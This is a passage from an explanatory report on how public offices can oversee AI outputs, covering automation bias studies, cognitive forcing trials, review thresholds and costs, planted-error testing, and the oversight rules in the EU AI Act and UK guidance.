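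A test result applies only to the model version the office tested. Yorke accessed GPT-4o through a general name that doesn't identify a dated version, so OpenAI could have changed the model between runs. An office should record the exact version and the prompt, and repeat the test when either changes. Results can vary slightly even without a change. When Yorke ran the default set-up five times with the same settings, 5.4% of the questions received a different label at least once.

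Staff should also keep checking a random share of the answers that the office normally leaves alone, because otherwise nobody will notice if their accuracy falls. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) illustrates the value of checking such cases with a simulation of US food assistance, in which AI flags possible payment errors. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, reviewing only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions down to a target error rate. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised that number to 25. When the AI flagged all the errors it could detect, the figures were 21 and 27. The combined method therefore depended less on how well the AI detected errors, although the simulation used assumed rates of detection and correction rather than data from real reviewers.

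### Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's

Checking a model's answer helps only if the checker can disagree with it. One common proposal is to have officials write down their own view before they see the answer. Psychologists call this a form of cognitive forcing, a procedure that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think.

In the best-known experiment, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), people tried to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal with advice from an AI. Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the advice did, mainly among people who enjoy effortful thinking. But *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that cognitive forcing also made people follow correct advice less often, which cancelled much of the benefit.

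*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) found the same trade-off in simulated court cases. In the study, 150 members of the public in Spain judged three criminal cases with witness statements that pointed clearly towards guilt or innocence. A supposed AI system rated the defendant's probability of guilt, correctly in the first two cases and wrongly in the third. One group gave their own judgement before seeing the rating, and the other gave it afterwards. Everyone also had to confirm or change the AI's rating while it was on the screen.

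| Share of participants who were right | Own judgement first | AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, in the case where the AI was wrong | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Own judgement, in both cases where the AI was right | 35.1% | 63.2% |
| Decision to confirm or change the AI's wrong rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |

The first row makes judging first look more helpful than it was, because the people in the first column had not yet seen the wrong rating. Once they saw it, their accuracy dropped to 43.2%, which was not significantly better than the other group's 34.2%. Recording a judgement first therefore did little to protect people from later advice. Few people in either group accepted the wrong rating outright, but many apparently settled on a "medium" probability of guilt, which was also wrong.

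The most relevant trial with professionals gives no clear reason to have them make their own judgment before seeing the model's. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial of clinician-AI*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues randomly assigned 70 US doctors to see a GPT-4 system's diagnosis either before or after making their own. Those who saw the AI's diagnosis first scored 85% on written cases, and those who saw it second scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the AI, doctors scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most for treatment, doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 percentage points higher than those who saw it second.

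Judging first took an average of 688 seconds a case, compared with 631 when doctors saw the AI's answer first. The 57-second gap was not statistically significant, but it grew to 92 seconds, or roughly 15% more time, when the researchers left out six doctors who had not followed the instructions. The extra time brought no measured gain. GPT-4 alone did at least as well as the doctors using it, so any procedure that made them rely on it less was likely to lower their accuracy. Judging first should be more useful where tests show that the model often makes mistakes the office's staff would not.

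In the trial, doctors who judged first pasted their answers into the system, and the AI tended to repeat them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI listed all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it was given them and 3% of the time when it was not. An office that wants an independent second opinion should therefore not give the model the official's view before it answers.

Time pressure can undo the benefits of any such procedure. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical staff estimating the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own, and gave it more weight when they were short of time. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) found that people writing essays could benefit from working alone before using a language model if they had enough time, but that otherwise the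 help could come too late. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three kinds of cognitive forcing did not reduce the influence of biased AI advice on judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

### Making errors easier to find and correct

Officials could also check the sources behind an answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people over-relied less on a model's answers when the answers listed sources. Yet participants opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time. The researchers had chosen reliable sources, so the links may have worked mainly by making good answers look credible. Invented or irrelevant sources could also make an answer look credible to a reader who doesn't open them.

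An office could instead require staff to open every source and record the passage that supports each claim. Kim's experiment doesn't show how much this would help, since participants didn't have to open any sources. Staff would catch invented quotations like those in the withdrawn court orders, but not a precedent that the model had left out.

Whether people check a model's answer depends heavily on how much effort checking takes. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less work than doing the task alone. A legal summary may meet that condition if it links each sentence to a source paragraph, but probably not if it just lists ten judgments at the end.

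Correcting an error should also be as easy as accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Many official systems make correction harder in this way. Agudo and colleagues imitated one of them, RisCanvi, which estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. In their imitation, one click confirmed the AI's rating, but changing it opened a further list of options.

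### Sending doubtful cases to a person

If a model can abstain, staff can concentrate on the cases it declines. Leaving the decision to the model is risky, because when Kumaran and colleagues let GPT-4o abstain, it withheld more right answers than wrong ones. A program that sends cases to staff when the model's confidence falls below a tested threshold should do better.

The cost of review depends on how many cases the threshold flags. If an office had 10,000 documents to sort and each review cost £10, Yorke's default set-up would send 3,600 to staff, costing £36,000. The set-up with step-by-step reasoning would send about 90, costing £900, but would leave nearly all the errors in place. A manager who saw only the smaller bill might think the model was doing well.

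If the threshold catches too many cases, reviewers may stop reading them properly. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes a formality once the volume of AI output persistently exceeds what reviewers can handle, especially if more output costs almost nothing. The paper cites an analysis of over two million research preprints, in which authors who adopted language models increased their output by between 24% and 89%, depending on their field and background. Reviewers' time did not grow to match. An office can guard against this by limiting how many cases each reviewer receives and letting the queue grow when there are too many. The delay is bad for the people waiting, but managers can see it, unlike the errors that hurried reviewers miss.

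### What the law and official guidance require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Suppliers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too readily.

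Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Wrong matches could do serious harm in all of these areas.

None of this applies yet. The EU had planned to start enforcing the high-risk rules on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, but lawmakers postponed them. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Lawmakers postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were delayed.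 By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

Warnings about automation bias may help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found in three experiments set in a medical context that such warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI system's biases. But *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law puts too much of the duty on suppliers, who can't control the conditions in which people use their systems, and that an obligation to make people "aware" is hard to enforce. Even when a supplier displays a warning, only the office can give its staff enough time to act on it.

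The Act requires the office to give overseers the competence, training, authority and support they need, as Yorke notes in an analysis of 37 UK and EU policy documents. A public body that builds a tool on a bought-in model and puts it into service under its own name may also count as the supplier, and would then have to do the testing itself. An official's ordinary search with a general chatbot may fall outside the high-risk rules.

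As of October 2026, UK guidance leaves most of these choices to each public body. Under the government's AI Playbook, civil servants should find objective measures of a tool's output and validate high-risk decisions, but the Playbook sets no common threshold. A guide from the audit offices recommends running the same prompt several times. The government's testing framework recommends checking whether users without technical training can spot false or irrelevant answers, and whether the system hands cases over to people when it should.

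The framework also gives an example pass mark: reviewers should find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. This may be reasonable for first drafts that someone will edit, but it would be far too low for answers that nobody checks, unless errors cost very little. If checking an answer costs £10, an 80% threshold for leaving answers unchecked makes sense only if an error costs no more than £50.

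An office also has to make sure that the people who use the tools know its written rules. Judge Neals's unwritten ban on AI did not stop the intern from using ChatGPT.

### Whether human oversight works

Most of these laws and guidelines assume that a person can catch a system's errors. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 such policies. Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that training or a right to override the system doesn't solve the problem. He also argues that the policies legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can defend a doubtful algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and then blame that person when something goes wrong.

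RisCanvi seems to fit this description. Agudo and colleagues cite figures showing that officials disagreed with its ratings only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it rated as high-risk went on to reoffend. Most of the agreement may have been with low-risk ratings, which could have been right, but nothing in the figures suggests that officials were correcting many of the false alarms.

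Green acknowledges a case that offers some evidence against his first argument. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes staff at a US child welfare hotline who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. They were less likely to follow its risk scores when a technical fault had made the scores wrong. The staff had other information about each family and knew the work well.

Expertise may also explain some of the conflict between experiments. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In five of the nine, online workers did tasks they had little knowledge of or stake in, such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. All four studies without automation bias tested experts on tasks from their own work, and the few studies that found it under similar conditions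 found much weaker evidence. This suggests that laboratory results exaggerate the problem for experienced officials, but it is weaker evidence about new staff or experts who have too many cases. Green told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" (quoted in Hindi, 2025, *Green*).

Newer AI systems may be harder to oversee because they carry out long tasks instead of giving a single score. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of people checking the work of AI agents. Participants who read the agent's record of its steps missed small errors with large consequences. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. Reviewers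 in an office would probably say such a display helped, even if their accuracy had not improved.

Offices can measure reviewers' performance directly by planting known errors among the cases they check and counting how many they find. If reviewers catch a share $d$ of the errors, checking an answer costs on average

$$k + (1-p)(1-d)L$$

If a model is right 90% of the time, a check costs £10 and an error costs £400, then leaving its answers unchecked costs an average of £40 each. Reviewers who caught every error would reduce this to £10, but reviewers who catch half reduce it only to £30. Checking is still worthwhile, but £20 of that £30 comes from errors a reviewer has approved. A second reviewer who also caught half the errors would raise the share caught to 75%, but only if the two didn't tend to miss the same ones, as they probably would if both had read the same persuasive explanation.

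Green proposes moving the burden of proof to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and show evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public could review the case. A test with planted errors could supply part of that evidence. The main drawback is delay, which also harms people when a tool is useful. In the study by Gosciak and colleagues, for example, caseworkers did better on average with a chatbot even though they often followed its mistakes. An agency should therefore compare the errors that get past its reviewers with the errors its staff make without AI, rather than with zero errors.
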